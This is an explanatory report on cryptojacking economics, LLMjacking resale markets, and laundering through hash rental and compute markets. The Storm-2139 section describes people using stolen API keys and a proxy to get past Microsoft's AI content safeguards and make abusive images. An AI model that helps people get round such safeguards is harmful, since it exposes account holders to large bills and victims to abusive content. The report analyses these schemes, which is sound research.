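Sysdig, the company that uncovered PurpleUrchin, produced the best-known estimate of what hijacked mining costs victims. In 2022 it calculated that attackers make $1 for every $53 they add to a victim's cloud bill. It based the figure on one campaign by TeamTNT, a group that attacks cloud systems and earns most of its criminal income from mining on them.

Sysdig found $8,120 in ten cryptocurrency wallets that TeamTNT had used, and estimated the victims' extra cloud bills at $430,000, about 53 times as much. Infosecurity Magazine's *Crypto-Thieves Cost Victims 53 Times What They Make* reports that the campaign used more than 10,000 compromised machines, so an average machine cost its owner about $43 and earned TeamTNT about 80 cents.

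The ratio is this poor because TeamTNT used general-purpose machines, which mine cryptocurrency inefficiently. Its software mined Monero, then the most profitable coin to mine on ordinary processors.

Renting a bigger machine doesn't much improve the ratio of cost to earnings. It mines faster, but its price rises roughly in line with its number of processors, according to Sysdig's report, quoted in Vumetric's *Cryptominers hijack $53 worth of system resources to earn $1* (2022). The ratio is therefore about the same for one server as for a thousand. It does depend on the coin's price, and would have fallen to about 26 if Monero had doubled in value and nothing else had changed.

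The ratio of 53 may not hold elsewhere, because it describes one group, one campaign and mainly one coin. TeamTNT may also have had wallets that Sysdig did not find, and Lang (2022) calls the full impact unknowable in *The Real Cost of Cryptomining*, Sysdig's analysis of the group. If Sysdig estimated the victims' costs from the coins it found, which seems likely, finding more coins would raise both numbers together and leave the ratio unchanged. If it counted the costs of all 10,000 machines separately, more coins would lower the ratio.

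The ratio was far lower for Parks, at about 3.5, and far higher for PurpleUrchin's free accounts, at about 750. The $2 million in the Mykolaiv case would imply $7 million of computing at Parks's ratio and $106 million at Sysdig's. There is no good way to choose between these estimates without knowing which coins were mined and on which machines.

### Why it still pays

A hijacker can profit at a ratio of 53 because someone else pays the $53. If TeamTNT had spent $1,000 of its own on servers and tools for the campaign, it would have made a profit of about $7,000, whether the victims lost $43,000 or $4.3 million. An honest miner who rented the same machines would have lost more than $420,000.

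Hijacking another thousand machines also adds little to the hijacker's own costs once they have written a program that guesses passwords or searches for exposed login details. Some attackers have collected cloud credentials within minutes of programmers accidentally publishing them on GitHub, and used them to start servers that mine cryptocurrency, according to Palo Alto Networks research cited by SecurityWeek. Others put miners inside software packages that people download and run themselves. These methods make it worthwhile to hijack a machine that will earn less than a dollar.

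Mining is also much less likely to attract police attention than other uses of a hacked server, as Vumetric notes. A hijacker who demands a ransom has to contact the victim and collect a payment, while a miner is paid by the network and doesn't need to contact the victim at all. The two Ukrainian arrests show that miners can be caught, but the Poltava suspect had allegedly been active for about seven years.

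The customer or the provider may end up paying the bill, depending on the contract and on whether the provider forgives the charge. Europol said the account holders in the Mykolaiv case faced the bills, while police in the 2025 case attributed the $4.5 million loss to the hosting company. Both have some reason to look for unusual use, but the customer may not check until the invoice comes.

### How common it is

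In 2022, Sysdig called cryptocurrency mining the most common outcome when attackers got into cloud systems. It also found miners in 36 percent of the malicious software packages it identified on Docker Hub. Google's security team reported in September 2022 that 65 percent of compromised cloud accounts had been used to mine cryptocurrency. ADMIN's *Cryptominers Target Cloud Infrastructure* repeats that figure.

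Both percentages are easy to misread. Google's is a share of compromised accounts, and doesn't show how many accounts were compromised. It may also overstate mining's share of all break-ins, because mining runs processors at full power and raises the bill, while an intruder who quietly copies files may never be noticed.

The figures are also four years old. Ethereum ended mining in the same month that Google published its report. Hijackers can still mine Monero and other coins, but the 2022 percentages are poor evidence of how common the practice is in 2026.

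As recently as July 2026, the security company Darktrace warned that attackers were hijacking AI gateways to mine cryptocurrency (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Experts warn AI gateways connected to Amazon Bedrock are being hijacked*). The article, published by TechRadar, described this as a new version of an old attack. An AI gateway is software that sits between a company's own programs and the AI models they use. These gateways were connected to Amazon Bedrock, through which AWS customers use AI models. An intruder who controls a gateway might also be able to steal access to the models, but these attackers wanted the computing power for mining.

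This finding and the 2025 arrest in Ukraine prove that hijacked mining continued after Ethereum's change, but a handful of incidents can't show whether it is growing or shrinking. Court cases are especially late evidence. The mining that Roach is accused of, for example, ended in 2019, seven years before he appeared in an American court.

### Stealing the work instead of the machine

An unknown attacker found a way to profit from other people's mining machines without breaking into them. Cimpanu (2026), in *BGP attack hijacks Bitcoin mining*, reports that the attack began on November 20, 2026, and hit Bitcoin miners in Latin America before spreading to other continents.

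Most miners send their work to a mining pool. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which addresses they can reach, and other networks often accept these announcements without checking them. The attacker announced false routes to the addresses of mining pools, so miners' machines sent their work to the attacker's servers. The attacker then submitted the work to real pools as its own and collected the payouts.

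According to the mining company Braiins, the attack succeeded only against machines using an older, unencrypted method of reporting to a pool. It was still under way when Braiins published its findings on November 25. Nobody knows how much the attacker took, because the attack affected several mining services.

The economics are quite unlike those of a hijacked cloud server, because the victims owned efficient, specialized machines and were already mining for profit. If the attacker collected the full value of the diverted work, every dollar it gained was a dollar that a miner would otherwise have earned. The miner's electricity and equipment might have cost somewhat less than that dollar, so the cost ratio would be around one or below it.

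The attacker put no criminal money into the machines, so a ratio near one, which would otherwise make laundering plausible, reflects only an efficient theft here. The payouts still look like ordinary mining income on the blockchain, which could make the theft harder to trace without the mining pools' records.

### Renting out hijacked power

TeamTNT reportedly added another source of income in 2024 by renting the computing power of hijacked machines to third parties. The group had already expanded from AWS to Microsoft's and Google's clouds, according to a 2023 analysis by Aqua Security and SentinelOne that SecurityWeek cites. Hijackers have also enrolled hijacked machines in networks that pay for computing in tokens. In a rental, however, the money comes from a customer and could itself be the proceeds of crime.

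Suppose a renter paid TeamTNT $80,000 in stolen cryptocurrency for enough computing power to mine $100,000 of new coins. The renter would make a profit and exchange the stolen coins for newly mined ones. TeamTNT could charge so little because it didn't pay for the machines. Their owners would face bills of $5.3 million, at Sysdig's ratio of $53 in costs for every $1 mined. A large loss to the victims therefore does not by itself rule out laundering by someone else.

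No public evidence shows that any of TeamTNT's customers did this, and they may just have wanted cheap mining. In the Ukrainian cases, the coins were the first proceeds of the alleged crime, and the police described no earlier criminal money going in. The same is true of the accusations against Roach and Stubbings. Although several of the defendants have not been tried, it is well established that people steal computing power and use it to produce coins. But none of these cases shows anyone using hijacked machines to move money from an earlier crime.

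A launderer would also have practical reasons to avoid renting mining power from a gang like TeamTNT. The gang could lose access to the hijacked machines as soon as their owners noticed the intrusion, and the launderer would be unlikely to get a refund. Legitimate companies also rent out mining power, and their machines are less likely to become unavailable halfway through the contract.

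## Stolen access to AI models, resold

Thieves who get into a company's AI account can sell access to it. Security researchers call the theft LLMjacking, whether or not the thief resells the access, after the large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots and coding assistants. The buyers want the computing itself and pay the thief for it, unlike in illicit cryptocurrency mining, where the cryptocurrency network pays the offender.

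Companies usually pay for a model by the token, a small chunk of text that the model reads or writes. Each request from their software carries an API key, a secret string that identifies the account to bill. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) compares the key to a credit card number, because anyone who holds it can spend on the account. According to Unit 42, many providers set no limit on the tokens an account can use, to avoid interrupting customers' work. Because they also bill after use, a thief can run up very large charges before the victim sees the bill.

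### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

In late July 2024, Microsoft noticed people using its customers' API keys to generate images that its rules forbid. The keys had been stolen, some of them from companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in federal court in Virginia on December 19, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures*. The court unsealed the case in mid-January 2025, according to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* (2025), and Microsoft named four of the defendants six weeks later.

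Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the group's members into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them; and users. The system's two main parts were a program that let people request images without writing code and a proxy server that used the stolen keys to pass their requests to Microsoft's AI service.

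Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) gives the fullest account of who did what. Microsoft alleges that Arian Yadegarnia of Iran controlled the image program's website and code. Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong allegedly kept a version of the proxy that worked with Google's cloud. Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam allegedly possessed stolen credentials and proxies for Microsoft's service and those of several other companies. Microsoft also linked a person in Illinois to the proxy software but dropped its claims against that person to avoid complicating any criminal case.

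Seven other defendants, still unnamed, were users. Microsoft says four made abusive images, including intimate images of celebrities who had not consented. The other three, who appear to live in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, gained access but do not seem to have broken the content rules. They may just have wanted to use a model without paying the official price.

Microsoft says the suppliers sold access along with detailed instructions, often in several tiers of service and payment. It gave no prices or sales figures, so the case can't be used to calculate a cost ratio. The dollar amounts in the complaint mostly come from the statutes. For example, Microsoft put its loss at more than $5,000 because the federal hacking law sets that threshold. It also asked for $200 to $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 circumventions of its technical controls. That comes to between $500,000 and $6.25 million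 on each of two counts, but this range reflects statutory penalties, not the bill for the stolen usage.

The only evidence of the size of the business is an email sent to Microsoft's lawyers. The sender described a proxy with more than 3,500 users and a group that might be stealing millions of dollars. This is weak evidence, because Microsoft received several emails from suspected members trying to blame one another.

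The court issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group depended on. Courts issue such orders before trial, without establishing that the defendants did what Microsoft alleges. Microsoft had already replaced the stolen keys, which it says ended access through them in September 2024. After the seizure, people on the group's channels speculated about who the defendants were and posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. In February 2025 Microsoft said it was preparing to refer the matter to prosecutors in the United States and abroad.

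### Marketplaces and their prices

*Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026), from the security company Pillar Security, describes a more openly commercial operation. This marketplace offered access to models from more than 30 providers, without their permission, at 40 to 60 percent below the official price. It advertised on Discord and Telegram and accepted cryptocurrency and PayPal. The researchers traced it to someone using the alias "Hecker", partly because a greeting in that name appeared on the site's administration page.

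Pillar found the operation by running a honeypot, a decoy that looked like a badly secured AI server. The decoy recorded 35,000 attack sessions in 40 days, in December 2025 and January 2026. (Pillar's average of 972 a day would fit 36 days better.) This figure does not measure the marketplace's trade. The sessions came from three groups of attackers, as Cohen and Fogel explain in a longer version of the report, and by late January a campaign with no confirmed link to the marketplace accounted for 60 percent of the traffic. The experiment is good evidence that attackers constantly look for such servers, but it is little evidence of what anyone earned or lost, because a decoy has no customers and runs up no bill.

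*The Rise of LLMJacking* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026), published in November, is based on break-ins that Google's incident-response business, Mandiant, investigated. One service, Jet Night, charged about $60 a month for unlimited use, and Google believes it ran on stolen keys. Sugue (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* that a service at that price shifted almost $1 million in model costs to a single company.

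Google calls these services "LLM Mixers" because they pool stolen access from several sources and sell it to subscribers. The name is unfortunate because these services hide where requests come from, while a cryptocurrency mixer pools coins from many owners to hide where the money came from.

Unit 42 describes a large gray market of "transfer stations", intermediaries that often advertise on Chinese-language shopping sites such as Taobao. One advertisement offered access to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for 32.9 yuan, or about $5. Many buyers are ordinary software developers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) attributes the demand to high prices and to restrictions on where providers will sell, which shut out many researchers in countries such as China. Unit 42 says many operators turn to stolen credentials because they cannot make money by buying tokens at full price and reselling them at a discount,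 but a low price alone does not prove that access was stolen.

Other cheap services run on free allowances. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, examined 513 open-source projects that repackage free access to AI models, 93 percent of which dated from 2026. They excluded access that relies solely on paid accounts, so their count does not measure LLMjacking. They also mention Poison Claude, a service that advertises cheap model use funded by AWS promotional credits. This resembles the trade in credit-bearing accounts, except that the buyer gets the model's output rather than the account.

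### What it costs the victims

Sysdig reported on LLMjacking in May 2024 and estimated that it could cost a victim up to $46,000 a day, according to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI. Over several months that year, Sysdig also counted more than 85,000 requests by attackers to Amazon Bedrock, the AWS model service, including 61,000 within three hours on July 11.

Attackers have since become much faster. Business Standard (2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike saw nearly 200,000 requests pass through one compromised account in two minutes before limits on the account slowed them. The requests varied in length and went to several models, and CrowdStrike thought that many came from a reseller's customers. Request counts are hard to convert into dollars because a request may contain anything from a few words to a long document.

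Google's figures are more useful because they come from charges to real accounts. Some victims ran up more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day, and some reached $1 million in total before anyone cut off the access, according to *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026). Unit 42 handled cases with nearly $1 million in charges. Companies are more likely to call in specialists after a large loss, though, so a typical victim probably loses much less.

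In several of Google's cases, the victim had never switched on the AI service that the thieves used. With no ordinary AI charges on its bill, the victim could spot the thieves' charges more easily, but it also had less reason to look for them. Unit 42 warns that victims have little chance of recovering the money.

### Resale and mining on the same budget

Suppose a thief controls a company's cloud account for a day and uses computing worth $100,000 at the provider's published prices. The thief could sell all of it as model access at the discounts Pillar found, or use it to mine cryptocurrency at one of the ratios from earlier cases.

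| Use of $100,000 of stolen computing | Thief's income | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Resale at 40 percent off | $60,000 | 1.7 |
| Resale at 60 percent off | $40,000 | 2.5 |
| Mining at Parks's ratio, on GPUs in 2021 | about $28,600 | 3.5 |
| Mining at Sysdig's 2022 ratio, on ordinary processors | about $1,900 | 53 |

At 50 percent off, the thief would make $50,000, about 26 times as much as by mining at Sysdig's ratio. Resale brings in more because buyers compare the thief's price with the provider's, so the thief can charge a good part of the official rate, whereas a mining payout does not depend on what the computing cost.

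The table makes resale look more profitable than it is in some ways. It assumes that the thief sells everything before the victim notices and keeps all the money. Google describes some criminals obtaining the access and others selling it, so two parties may have to share the $50,000.

With an unlimited plan, the ratio depends on how much subscribers use. A Jet Night subscriber who used $120 of model time in a month would produce a ratio of 2, but one who used $3,180 would produce a ratio of 53, no better than Sysdig's figure for mining. If 1,000 subscribers together used $1 million of model time in a month, the seller would collect $60,000, a ratio of about 17. The seller can accept that ratio because the victim pays for the heavy users' model time.

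A stolen key that works only with an AI model cannot run mining software, so the thief can only use the model or sell the access. Thieves who control a whole cloud account can also mine cryptocurrency, but Google expects criminals to favor LLMjacking over cryptojacking from now on, according to Muncaster. One reason may be that LLMjacking runs up charges faster. At the daily rate that Google saw at some victims, five days of charges would exceed what TeamTNT's entire mining campaign cost its victims.

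### Customers leave a trail

Unlike a miner, a reseller has to find customers, collect their money and keep the service running. The marketplace that Pillar studied advertised where investigators could read the advertisements, and payments through PayPal leave records with a company that has to identify its customers. Cryptocurrency payments are harder to connect to a person, but they remain visible on the blockchain. The reseller also has to track who has paid and how much they have used, and those records would help an investigator who seized the server.

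Microsoft says it identified the defendants in its Storm-2139 lawsuit through its own investigation and through discovery, the process by which a party to a lawsuit obtains evidence from others. The first complaint named nobody. By February 2025, Microsoft had four names and had found three more users, and suspected members were writing to its lawyers about each other.

According to Unit 42, customers of transfer stations can buy the seller's own credits anonymously and spend them on model access. An investigator who found the seller might then learn how much each customer had used, but not who the customer was.

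### No documented laundering through resale

Neither Microsoft's complaint nor the published accounts of the Google, Pillar and Unit 42 investigations describe anyone using resale to disguise money from another crime. Microsoft accused Storm-2139 of wire fraud and misusing access credentials, but not money laundering. The sellers may well launder their income, but the laundering would come after the sale, as it came after the mining in Parks's case.

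In a hypothetical scheme, someone with $100,000 in stolen cryptocurrency could buy model access at full price, resell it at half price and receive $50,000 from real customers. The cost ratio would be 2, so the person would give up half the money, compared with a fifth in the hypothetical hash rental example. A reseller could also pay dirty money into the business in the names of fake subscribers. This version of the false invoice would need almost no computing. The anonymous credits would make fake subscribers easier to create, although Unit 42 does not report anyone using the credits this way.

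Mandiant and Unit 42 were not well placed to see such a scheme because they were helping victims, whose records show what the thieves used but not who paid the reseller. Finding out where the customers' money came from would require the reseller's accounts or the payment companies' records. A practical objection to the idea is that a launderer needs income with a believable legal source, and a business that sells stolen AI access at half price would struggle to explain its income to a bank.

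## Stolen cryptocurrency spent on rented mining power: APT43

In March 2023 Mandiant reported that North Korean spies had probably spent stolen cryptocurrency on rented mining power and received newly mined coins in return. This is the clearest reported case of someone using computing to launder money from an earlier crime. But nearly everything publicly known about it comes from Mandiant, and nobody has published the sums involved.

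### What Mandiant found

APT43 is Mandiant's name for a group also known as Kimsuky and Thallium (WIRED, *Flipping Coins*, 2023). According to *APT43* (Plan, Ta and colleagues, 2023), Mandiant has tracked the group since 2018, and the group's interests match those of the Reconnaissance General Bureau, North Korea's main foreign intelligence service. The group mostly spies on governments, companies, universities and think tanks in South Korea, Japan, Europe and the United States, with a particular interest in nuclear policy. It also steals cryptocurrency to pay for the servers and web domains it needs for spying, which saves the North Korean government the expense.

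Mandiant's announcement states as fact that APT43 uses stolen cryptocurrency to buy hash rental and cloud mining services. The full report is more cautious, referring to the "likely use of hash rental and cloud mining services" to launder stolen coins in a passage quoted by CryptoNewz's *New Report Exposes How North Korean Hackers Use Cloud Computing*. The same passage mentions payment methods, aliases and addresses that the group used for purchases, so Mandiant probably saw some record of these purchases. Press accounts of the report do not name a rental company or trace any payment from a theft to newly mined coins.

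APT43 probably stole modest sums. Mandiant did not say how much the group had stolen, only that it was enough for the group to finance itself, according to OODA Loop's *North Korean hacking group APT43 found to rely on cryptocurrency crime*. In CyberScoop's *North Korean hackers turn to ‘cloud mining’ for crypto*, Mandiant analyst Joe Dobson said that the group did not need $100 million to rent servers and would rob anyone with money in a cryptocurrency wallet.

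APT43 had more reason than an ordinary thief to launder its coins, because it also had a spying operation to hide. If it paid for a server with coins from a known theft, an investigator tracing the coins might find the server and learn what the group was doing with it. APT43 may therefore have been willing to pay more for laundering than its small thefts would suggest.

### How the trail breaks

An ordinary Bitcoin payment refers to the earlier transactions in which the sender received the coins, and investigators follow these references from wallet to wallet. Newly mined coins have no earlier transactions to trace.

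In a hash rental, the thief sends stolen coins to the rental company, and an investigator can trace them that far. The company then mines for the thief's account at a mining pool, and the pool pays new coins into the thief's new wallet. Nothing on the blockchain connects the mining with the payment to the rental company.

The rental company now has the stolen coins and could run into trouble when it tries to deposit them at an exchange. This gives it a commercial reason to care where its customers' money comes from.

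Private records still link the two sets of coins. A rental company like the one FinCEN considered in 2014 can match a payment to a mining account, and the pool can match that account to a wallet. An investigator would need records from both, perhaps from two countries. A cloud mining company that pays out the coins itself would have all of these records, if it kept them.

### The Chainalysis study of mining pools

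In June 2023 the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis argued that ordinary criminals were also using mining to launder money. It cited Mandiant's finding but attributed the laundering to the Lazarus Group, a different North Korean operation that US officials have accused of much larger thefts. Economy Middle East's *Cryptocurrency mining pools and money laundering* reproduces the Chainalysis study.

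Chainalysis studied deposit addresses, which exchanges give customers for paying coins into their accounts. It found 372 that had received at least $1 million from mining pools and any amount from ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Between January 2018 and the time of the study, those addresses received $158.3 million from ransomware wallets. Chainalysis called this a significant share of all the ransomware money that reached exchanges, and expected the figure to grow as it identified more ransomware wallets.

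One address at a mainstream exchange had received $94.2 million, including $19.1 million from ransomware and $14.1 million from mining pools. According to SC Media, the ransomware money came from four wallet addresses and the mining money from three pools. In some cases, the ransomware wallets had also sent money to a mining pool, directly or through other wallets. Chainalysis thought the criminals might be passing money through the pool so that the exchange would mistake it for mining income.

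The same method produced a larger figure for scams. Exchange addresses with at least $1 million of mining income had received just under $1.1 billion from scammers since 2018, and nearly $1.8 billion from all types of crime combined.

Chainalysis's other detailed example is BitClub Network, which took hundreds of millions of dollars from investors between 2014 and 2019 by promising huge returns from Bitcoin mining. In 2019, before US prosecutors indicted its administrators, BitClub moved millions of dollars' worth of bitcoin to wallets that Chainalysis associates with laundering services in Russia. Over the next three years, those wallets sent bitcoin to deposit addresses at two exchanges. Between October 2021 and August 2022, a Russian mining operation sent millions of dollars' worth of bitcoin to the same addresses.

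One of the laundering wallets had also received money from BTC-e, a Russian exchange that authorities shut down in 2017 for facilitating money laundering. Chainalysis thought the launderers might have mixed the BitClub and BTC-e money with mining income to make it all look mined.

### What a shared address can prove

A shared deposit address shows that ransomware money and mining money reached the same exchange account, but not that the ransomware money went through mining. Chainalysis suggested that many of the criminals behind the $158.3 million might be passing their money off as mining income without sending it through a mining pool. The figure therefore can't be reported as the amount criminals laundered through mining.

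A shared account could also belong to a broker who trades for many clients, including some miners and some criminals. About $61 million of the $94.2 million came from neither ransomware nor mining pools, which would be normal for a broker. The account could also belong to a genuine miner who deals in illicit coins. Each of the 372 addresses received at least $1 million from mining pools, so together they received at least $372 million, more than twice their ransomware income. Many of the account holders may really have been miners, or have had miners as clients.

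In the BitClub example, Chainalysis reports that the BTC-e money reached the exchanges between March 2017 and November 2018. The payments it identified from the Russian mining operation started almost three years later, so they could not have disguised the BTC-e money when it arrived. Those payments did overlap with the BitClub transfers, but the two businesses might also have shared a broker.

The Hacker News' *Cloud Mining to Launder Cryptocurrency* (2023) gives a smaller figure that is more relevant to laundering through pools. The cumulative value sent from ransomware wallets to exchanges through mining pools reportedly rose from less than $10,000 in early 2018 to almost $50 million in early 2023. Chainalysis's own text describes this only as money sent to the pools and adds that nobody can trace coins through a pool, so where the money went next is an inference. A cumulative total cannot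 fall, so its rise is weak evidence that the practice was speeding up.

Laundering through a mining pool's wallet doesn't require any mining, although The Hacker News and SC Media both described the study as being about cloud mining. Someone who can deposit stolen coins with a pool and withdraw different ones is using the pool as a mixer. This would cost very little because no machines have to run, but it would depend on the pool accepting deposits, which is unusual for a business that exists to pay miners. A hash rental customer, by contrast, buys real computing and receives newly created coins. APT43 is the only named group that researchers have publicly linked to laundering by hash rental, and Chainalysis's figures do not show how many others have tried it.

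### The Prince Group prosecution

US prosecutors alleged laundering through mining on a much larger scale in October 2025, when they charged Chen Zhi, chairman of the Cambodian conglomerate Prince Group, with conspiring to commit wire fraud and money laundering. They say the group ran compounds where it forced trafficked workers to defraud people online. The indictment (Department of Justice, 2025) alleges that Chen and others used the proceeds to fund large mining businesses that "produced large sums of clean bitcoin". One of them, Lubian, was for a time the sixth-largest Bitcoin mining operation in the world.

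Chen allegedly boasted that "the profit is considerable because there is no cost". Prosecutors take this to mean that the victims had paid for everything.

The accompanying forfeiture complaint (Department of Justice, 2025) contains better evidence of deliberate mixing than a shared deposit address. Newly mined coins usually make up more than 80 to 90 percent of what a mining operation's addresses receive, but they made up only 30 percent at Lubian's addresses. FBI analysts also found that one wallet received bitcoin from an exchange in amounts and at times that closely matched a mining pool's payments to it. Coincidence or a shared broker would not easily explain this match.

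Prosecutors say Prince Group controlled the mining businesses, so this was not hash rental. A launderer who owns the machines can sell them afterwards and does not need to explain anything to a rental company. But owning a mine takes far more money and organization than renting a few machines, and it leaves behind company accounts and power bills.

No court has yet tested the case, and Chen denies the charges. Cambodia extradited him to China in January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *US’s Mysterious $15 Billion Crypto Haul Faces Questions in Court* (2026) reports that in March his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the forfeiture case, arguing that the US government had failed to link the coins to any crime. The government holds about 127,271 bitcoin, worth around $15 billion when it announced the case and roughly $9 billion by March.

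No public prosecution or official confirmation of APT43's hash rental appears to have followed Mandiant's report.

### The price of laundering $100,000

Hash rental suits laundering better than ordinary cloud servers do because mining machines are efficient. The owner of a mining machine can always mine with it instead of renting it out, and so has little reason to charge much less than the machine would earn. A customer who wants a profit won't pay much more than that, so the price should stay fairly close to the expected mining income.

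What the launderer gets back depends mainly on the rental premium, meaning how much more the rental costs than the machine is likely to earn:

coins received = payment × (1 − pool fee) ÷ (1 + rental premium)

The Block's *North Korean group used crypto to launder stolen funds* (2023) quotes Mandiant as saying only that these services work "for a fee", so the premiums below and the 2 percent pool fee used throughout are assumptions.

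| Rental premium | New coins for $100,000 | Cost of laundering | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | $93,333 | $6,667 | 1.07 |
| 10 percent | $89,091 | $10,909 | 1.12 |
| 22.5 percent | $80,000 | $20,000 | 1.25 |
| 50 percent | $65,333 | $34,667 | 1.53 |

The fees of competing laundering services are equally hard to determine. If a mixer keeps 3 percent and a dealer buys stolen coins at 15 percent below market value, the mixer would return $97,000 on $100,000 of coins and the dealer $85,000. Hash rental would then be cheaper than the dealer at any premium below about 15 percent, but cheaper than the mixer only below about 1 percent.

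At a 10 percent premium, the launderer would pay about $7,900 more than the mixer charges but would get coins with a better history. An exchange that recognizes the mixer may refuse coins from it, while coins from a mining pool look like ordinary business income. CyberScoop reports that APT43 seems to have turned to cloud mining partly because the police were paying more attention to mixers. Mining is also a legal business, so the launderer can cite it to a bank as the source of the money.

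Hash rental is slower and less certain than it looks in the table. If the network's total computing power rose by 10 percent more than the rental price allowed for, the $89,091 would fall to about $81,000. The rental company might also defraud the launderer, who would find it hard to report the loss to the police. BitClub, for example, defrauded investors who thought they were paying for Bitcoin mining.

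### A small part of a large trade

Mining seems to account for little of the cryptocurrency that criminals launder. Chainalysis estimates that they laundered more than $82 billion in 2025, up from $10 billion in 2020, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026). The Record's *Chinese money launderers moved more than $16 billion of illicit crypto* reports that Chinese-language networks handled $16.1 billion of the 2025 total, or about $44 million a day. At that rate, they would process the $158.3 million of ransomware money in Chainalysis's mining study in less than four days, and the study's $1.8 billion from all types of crime in about six weeks.

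The $1.8 billion built up over about five and a half years, or roughly $330 million a year. That yearly average is about 3 percent of Chainalysis's laundering estimate for 2020 and 0.4 percent of its estimate for 2025. The true share for mining could be much lower, since a shared address does not prove laundering. It could also be higher, because successful hash rental would not show up in this kind of study. The new coins would reach the exchange as mining income, with no visible connection to a crime.

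However, the supply of new coins limits how much money hash rental can launder. The Bitcoin network created about 450 coins a day in 2025. The government's valuation of the Prince Group coins implies a price of nearly $118,000 each in October 2025, and at that price a year's new bitcoin would be worth about $19 billion. Even if launderers had rented every Bitcoin mining machine in the world, they could have replaced less than a quarter of the $82 billion. Other mineable coins would raise the limit somewhat, but hash rental could never handle most of the trade.

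Estimates of the trade are rough. The blockchain records wallet addresses, but it is difficult to identify the people behind them (Insurance Journal, 2026). The Senate Banking Committee's *National Security Advisory Open Source Reporting on Risks Posed by Digital Assets* cites an estimate from another analysis company, TRM, that Chinese laundering networks processed over $100 billion. That is about six times Chainalysis's figure for those networks, and more than its figure for all cryptocurrency laundering.

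Recent accounts of laundering stolen cryptocurrency emphasize other methods. The Record mentions money mules (people who move criminal money through their own accounts), services that accept stolen cryptocurrency, and services that swap one cryptocurrency for another. North Korea's stolen coins can now pass through organized crime networks, human intermediaries and cash, according to *North Korea turns to crime networks, mules to launder stolen crypto* (2026) from RUSI, a British defence institute. Neither account mentions hash rental, which may always have suited APT43 better than other groups because it needed small amounts of very clean money.

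### Checking the customer and the coins

Chainalysis called for mining pools and hash rental companies to use "more strenuous wallet screening measures in addition to KYC" (customer identity checks). Wallet screening means comparing the source of a payment with a list of addresses linked to crime and rejecting the payment if there is a match. It is unclear from this wording how many of these companies already identified their customers in 2023, and there appears to be no public survey of what they ask for today. In its 2014 letter, FinCEN found that one rental company was not a money transmitter, which gave US rental companies little legal reason to identify their customers.

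A name check alone would probably not have stopped APT43. Mandiant found that the group opened accounts with stolen personal information and used invented identities to buy equipment and services. The security company Recorded Future (2023) warned that North Korean hackers might use their theft victims' personal details to set up laundering accounts. A rental company that asked for a name and date of birth could have received those of a real person other than the customer.

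Screening the payment avoids this problem, because stolen coins have the same history whatever name the customer gives. But it works only if someone has already linked the sending wallet to a theft. That is more likely after a theft from a large exchange, when investigators around the world are watching the coins, than after the small thefts from individuals that Dobson described, which some victims may never have reported.

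Exchanges can also look at everything an account receives, as Chainalysis urged them to do. The Prince Group complaint shows how this might work. A customer who claims to be a miner should receive mostly newly mined coins, but at the exchange address that received $94.2 million, only 15 percent of the money came from mining pools. The exchange could have asked the customer where the rest came from.

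## Decentralized compute markets

An investigator tracing money through a hash rental needs private records, but much of the record on a decentralized compute market is public. Anyone can look up which account rented a machine, which account supplied it and what the renter paid. However, the accounts are identified only by strings of characters, which may not lead to a name.

Akash is one of the better-documented markets. Its renters run AI models, websites, game servers and other software on the machines of independent owners, whom Akash calls providers. Overclock Labs, the company that develops Akash, does not own the machines.

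### One rental on Akash

To rent an Nvidia H100 for ten hours on Akash, a customer writes a file listing the software to run, the hardware it needs and the highest acceptable price. The customer then submits a request to Akash's blockchain with a deposit of at least about $5, and an order opens for about five minutes, according to Akash Network's *Deployments & Lifecycle*.

Providers run software that watches for orders and bids on them, usually within two minutes. A bid contains a price, the provider's account address and features such as the machine's location. Providers must put down a deposit with every bid and get it back when the bid closes. Akash Network's *How does the Marketplace work?* explains that bidding should not be free, partly for security reasons.

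The renter picks a bid, not necessarily the cheapest, and the blockchain records a lease. The renter then sends the provider a detailed specification, called the manifest, over an encrypted connection. The provider's machine usually starts the software within a minute.

The marketplace software holds the renter's deposit in escrow and releases it to the provider as the machine runs. Akash prices leases by the block, the batch of transactions that its blockchain adds about every six seconds. Akash Network's *GPU Rental Pricing* gives an average H100 price of $2.73 an hour, or just under half a cent per block. A renter who deposited $30 and used an H100 for ten hours at that price would spend $27.30 and get $2.70 back on closing the lease. If the deposit ran out before then, the renter's software would stop immediately.

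This arrangement would have prevented the frauds of Parks and Ho. An Akash provider never extends credit, so it can avoid that kind of loss without knowing who the renter is. It has much less protection against a renter who pays promptly with stolen money.

### Tokens, credits and fees

Renters used to pay in AKT, Akash's token, or in USDC, a cryptocurrency whose price tracks the dollar. Since March 23, 2026, they have paid with ACT, a credit worth about one dollar of computing. They can get ACT by exchanging AKT for it at AKT's recent market price. They can also pay by credit card through Console, Akash's web interface, which then buys the AKT for them.

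In an example from *What Burn-Mint Equilibrium Means for Akash* (Javed, 2026), a renter gives up about 877 AKT for $1,000 of credit when AKT is at $1.14. If AKT has risen to $1.50 when the provider collects its money, the provider receives 667 AKT, still worth $1,000. Akash's documents are inconsistent about whether providers receive AKT directly or receive ACT and convert it, but either way they end up with a token they can sell.

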